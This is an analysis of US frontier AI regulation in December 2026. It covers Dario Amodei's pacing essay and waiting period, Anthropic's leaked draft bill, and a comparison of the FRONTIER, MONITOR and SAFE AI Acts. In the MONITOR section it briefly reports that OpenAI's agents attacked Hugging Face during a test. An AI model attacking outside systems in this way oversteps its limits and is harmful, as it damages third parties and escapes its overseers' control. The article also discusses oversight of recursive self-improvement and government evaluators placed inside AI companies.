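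Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at the offer. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. After reading the second essay, he revised the 50 to 85. If six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement took off, an assumption he considered optimistic, the pledge would add only 84 days of delay. Lifland was more favorable, calling the delay from the 14-day version "non-negligible" and saying he thought it useful for a company to practice.

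#### Pacing tied to safety

Unlike the waiting period, which would delay development for a set time, the fifth principle would make the pace depend on safety work. The government would stop a company from training or deploying a model that reached certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". For instance, if a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer would first have to show that its safeguards had improved enough to prevent this.

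Lifland preferred to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would be easier to enforce, because counting chips and hours is simpler than judging whether safeguards have improved enough. But it would slow all developers, however careful they were. Amodei's rule would let a company move faster once its safety work had caught up, which gives companies a better reason to invest in safety if regulators can tell real improvements from superficial ones. Someone would also have to set the thresholds, and the draft had denied Commerce that power.

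Anthropic had also voluntarily slowed some of its work. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to The Straits Times, the company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also pushed back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

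*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" given that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought his model understated the effect a little. Both could be right, since Amodei was measuring how far the delay set Anthropic back in the race and Lifland was measuring how much time it gained for everyone else. Research continued during the delay, so the next training run could start with better methods.

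### A floor for most purposes

On state laws, Amodei wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". This was a large change from the draft and went further than the June Framework, which had accepted preemption in return for a strong enough federal law.

But "primarily" leaves room for exceptions, as does his statement that states should be free to go further in "most areas". Cimino had said in October that common federal standards made sense for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting. If those two subjects were the exceptions, Anthropic would still be asking Congress to override much of what California, New York and Illinois law requires, and Amodei's new position would be close to what Cimino had already promised. If the exceptions were narrower, the states would keep most of their laws.

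Amodei also wanted federal regulation to leave tort liability intact, so that people harmed by an AI company could still sue it for failing to take reasonable care. The Framework had taken the same position and, by Cimino's account, so had the draft.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points, having called the October draft unacceptable. He would allow at most a very narrow preemption clause for frontier safety, limited to what the federal law already covered. He was less impressed by the essay's introduction, where he thought Amodei asserted without argument that good practice would make AI safe. He also thought that the standards at the "top" of Anthropic's race were still far too low, and that the company made others race faster by racing to lead the industry.

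### Amodei's account of the draft

Bullock, the lawyer at LawAI who had attacked the draft's evaluation rules, argued that people should judge Anthropic by its actions. By that standard, the text it had given congressional offices mattered more than an essay about the law its chief executive wanted. Amodei answered in a long post on X, which reports date to Monday, 7 December.

Amodei wrote that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that his team had tried to turn the Advanced AI Framework into legislative text. The result was "too broad on preemption". He had not read it, and he took responsibility for the mistakes. According to EconoTimes, he also said the team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document instead of a set of legislative concepts. He did not regard the document as a formal bill, and he said Anthropic's position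 on regulation had not changed.

Amodei's account is plausible. Cimino had also said that lawmakers asked for the text, and a chief executive preparing a record share offering could easily miss a document sent to a few offices. The account would also explain why the draft contradicted the Framework that Amodei had promoted in June. But it doesn't explain why a company spokesperson, on the day of the leak, presented the draft as the Framework in legislative form. Either nobody had compared the two texts closely by then, or those who had didn't consider the differences important.

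The draft also had problems besides preemption. Overbroad drafting does not explain the self-certified evaluators, the ban on federal standards or the court procedure. At least the court procedure looks deliberate, since Cimino had defended it in October. Amodei took a different position on all three in his essay, but in the published accounts of his post, preemption was the only flaw he named in the draft's provisions.

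Amodei's claim that Anthropic's position had not changed is right if it means that the company never stopped supporting regulation. But the essay was stricter than the Framework on licensing, internal use and state laws, and it added a waiting period.

### Objections to a chief executive shaping the law

Some critics objected to Amodei's role more than to his proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, said he had "once again" asked the government to impose his own rules on all frontier AI companies. It also reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Brian Merchant had made a similar objection from the left in October.

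After the December post, some social media users asked whether Anthropic's approach would disadvantage open-source AI developers, EconoTimes reported. They had some reason to ask, since regulators would probably want stronger evidence of safety before a company published weights that nobody could later recall.

Self-interest explains the essay less well than it explains the draft. A waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the best model, since its rivals could use the time to catch up, and Anthropic was among the leaders. Licensed testing and a power to block internal training would give officials more control over a company they had already punished. The rules would cost large companies relatively less than small ones, but how much this helped Anthropic would depend on which developers the law covered.

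Publishing the essay also exposed it to outside criticism, which the confidential draft had avoided until it leaked. Within two days, several critics had modeled the waiting period and published objections to it.

Amodei said he would personally join lobbying on state and federal AI policy in the coming months. He also suggested that Anthropic could help lawmakers assess bills against its principles, according to EconoTimes. That could give the company influence over many bills without writing them. He promised to support measures that fit the principles but offered no replacement for the leaked text, so it was still unclear how Anthropic would define an unacceptable risk or which state laws it would still override.

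## The rival bills in Congress by December 2026

By 4 December 2026, three proposals in Congress went further than Anthropic's leaked draft. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

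The shift away from overriding state AI laws took less than three months. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that senators were negotiating. It would have given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm, and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have preempted state AI laws. In October, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino was still defending preemption, partly as necessary to win some members' votes. Seven weeks later, none of the three main bills included it.

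### Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act

Trahan's most important change was to stop preempting stronger state laws. The July bill would have stopped states from making their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Under the revised bill, California, New York and Illinois could keep their stricter rules, and other states could go further. Massachusetts, for example, could adopt the four-month evaluation interval proposed in its Senate.

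The change also closes a gap in the July bill, which would have preempted state rules before the first federal framework and audit duties took effect. State rules can now cover that period.

Some supporters of the July bill had been content with less. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the advocacy group Public Knowledge backed that version after Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, limited preemption to catastrophic risk. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, also called the July bill unusually promising. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, but Trahan says they are still talking.

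Hashim and colleagues considered the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text let a regulator write binding rules on safety frameworks and evaluators' licenses, but apart from a broad cost-benefit test, it set no level of safety a model had to reach. Each company would choose its own danger thresholds, and each evaluator would use its own methods to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The revised bill still relies on independent evaluators, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about similar models without either breaking a federal standard.

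One argument for this design is that competing evaluators can change their methods without waiting for a new rule. The science of testing models for catastrophic risks is young, and a government test written in 2027 could be out of date a year later. But the regulator then has to spot a lenient evaluator before a disaster exposes it.

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would evaluate the models. This would in effect license the models, unlike the July FRONTIER Act, which licensed evaluators.

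The bills differ on whether customers can use a model while nobody is sure if it is dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act, the model stays on the market until a judge or the Secretary of Commerce orders it off, whereas under MONITOR customers would not get it until it was approved. If a model could break into a power grid, for example, a competent evaluator under MONITOR would find the problem before release, so the grid would not be exposed for weeks during a legal dispute.

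A lot depends on what happens if the regulator fails to decide. The US has tried two approaches with new chemicals. Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency had not acted within 90 days of being notified. Congress then required the agency to decide on each new chemical before a company could start making it. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency had finished its reviews within 90 days less than 10 percent of the time since 2017.

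A delay like that could erase an AI company's lead over its rivals. An official who disliked the company could also hold up its model without giving a reason. Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about this after the Fable 5 order. A firm deadline would help, along with a right to go to court if the regulator misses it.

A rule about release also does little about dangers that arise before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a release permit alone would not have prevented it. In September, Schiff (2026) had also called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation would make every company accept them.

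### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had released the discussion draft by 4 December. Like the Great American AI Act in June, it is a draft for comment that its sponsors have not yet introduced. Hashim and colleagues judged it the strongest of the three proposals.

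#### Government evaluators

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Evaluator shopping would largely disappear, because a company could not replace a strict government evaluator with a lenient private one. But officials who work inside a company can grow too close to it. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. The government would also have to compete with the companies that build frontier models to recruit people able to test them.

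#### Liability

Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when even the developer cannot explain why an agent acted as it did. If the new liability did not depend on carelessness, a company in Hugging Face's position would only have to prove that the developer's agents had attacked it and how much the attack had cost.

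The SAFE AI Act combines liability with checks before deployment, so it avoids part of the objection critics made to Anthropic's 2024 proposal for California.

#### Limits on the pace of development

Hashim and colleagues say this is the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

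These powers could cover both Amodei's pacing rule and the cap Lifland preferred, since computing power is one of the inputs to development. But the bill permits CAISI to set limits and doesn't require it to. If CAISI's leaders saw no need for limits, companies could go as fast as before.

#### The 18-month wait

The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the bill became law in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month President Trump's term ends. If Jack Clark's earliest date for full recursive self-improvement is right, the rules on it would take effect after it had already happened.

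CAISI would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. Other duties, such as reporting incidents, need much less preparation and could start sooner. In the meantime, the government would depend on emergency orders, which Jacobs described as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Those orders would be poorly suited to a danger that built up over a year.

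### The five texts side by side

| | Who checks the evaluators | Who can block a model, and on what showing | Can an agency update the standards? | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves | A federal judge, if Commerce shows an imminent enumerated risk above the harm threshold | No | Lose force on three subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The Under Secretary, who grants and revokes licenses | The Secretary of Commerce, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, for the contents of safety frameworks | Lose force on three subjects |
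| FRONTIER Act, revised | The new Commerce regulator | The government, if the model is dangerous | There are no binding federal safety standards | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | The new Commerce regulator | No release without approval | The regulator sets up the evaluations | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act | The evaluators work for the government | The Secretary of Commerce, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders for immediate danger | Yes; the government sets standards, and CAISI can limit the pace | Stay in force |

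All five texts give the Commerce Department the leading role, so each depends on the department being willing to use its powers. But the three newer bills leave states free to pass stronger laws if Commerce does little.

### Where Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House stand

Anthropic has no known public position on any of the three newer bills. Amodei has promised to support measures that fit the principles he published on 30 November, and the SAFE AI Act comes closest to those principles. It includes embedded evaluators, a way to limit self-improvement, and a power to control the pace of development, and it lets officials decide instead of a judge. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave out several of these. MONITOR matches Amodei's comparison with aircraft better than Anthropic's June Framework did.

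Two parts of the SAFE AI Act would test Anthropic's promise. Amodei asked Congress only to leave existing liability law intact, while the bill would create new liability. He also wanted federal law to be "primarily" a floor, but Rep. Sara Jacobs's office quotes her calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" without that qualification. If Anthropic still wants common federal rules on public disclosure and incident reporting, it will have to ask the sponsors for an exception.

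OpenAI has no known position on the three bills either. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", but this falls short of endorsing a regulator with power over OpenAI's releases. At the state level, the company supported the Illinois audit law but disagreed with Anthropic over the stricter Massachusetts proposal.

The White House's position is harder to determine because its formal policy and its conduct differ. Mills (2026) noted in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment. Yet Hashim and colleagues wrote that MONITOR would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

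The administration already asks companies for some of what the bills would require. But a statute would also bind the government to procedures that officials could not change from one company to the next. That might appeal to the companies more than to the White House, which has not publicly said whether it would accept any of the three bills.

### The next Congress

None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. The July FRONTIER Act had not moved past referral to two House committees by early September, according to LegiScan, and Schiff introduced MONITOR with only a month left. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that lapses, so the December texts are mainly opening positions for the next Congress.

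Democrats will then control both chambers, so they will choose the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get hearings and votes. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. In October she published six principles for governing frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). She may prefer a bill based on those principles to any of the three existing bills.

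The change helps all three bills in the House, where a simple majority is enough. The Senate is more difficult because Democrats will have far fewer than the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. The SAFE AI Act has the best start in winning Republican support because Maloy, a House Republican, already backs it, but it would still need many Republican senators. The revised FRONTIER Act would require less of companies and might attract more Republicans, particularly if Obernolte returned. MONITOR has no Republican backer and would require the kind of licensing that Trump's order ruled out, so it is probably the hardest to pass.

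The sponsors could also combine their bills. Trahan and Beyer worked together in September, when they led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). A merged bill might, for instance, use licensed private evaluators until the government had enough of its own, which would shorten the 18-month wait.

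Trump could veto whatever passed, and he has a reason to, because none of the three bills would preempt state laws. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so many Republicans would have to vote against their own president. They have done so before. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal the legal protection of online platforms. Congress overrode him within ten days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But that bill paid for the armed forces and had passed Congress every year for 59 years, and a frontier AI bill would have no such tradition behind it.

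Republicans have their own reasons to want a law. A poll for Transformer's series on the 2028 election found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. In the same series, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

Republicans would most likely demand preemption of state laws in return for their votes. Democrats could refuse and risk a veto, or they could do as Trahan did in July and give up some state powers for a federal law with licensed evaluators and a usable emergency power. Amodei plans to join the lobbying himself, and the word "primarily" leaves him room to support either choice.
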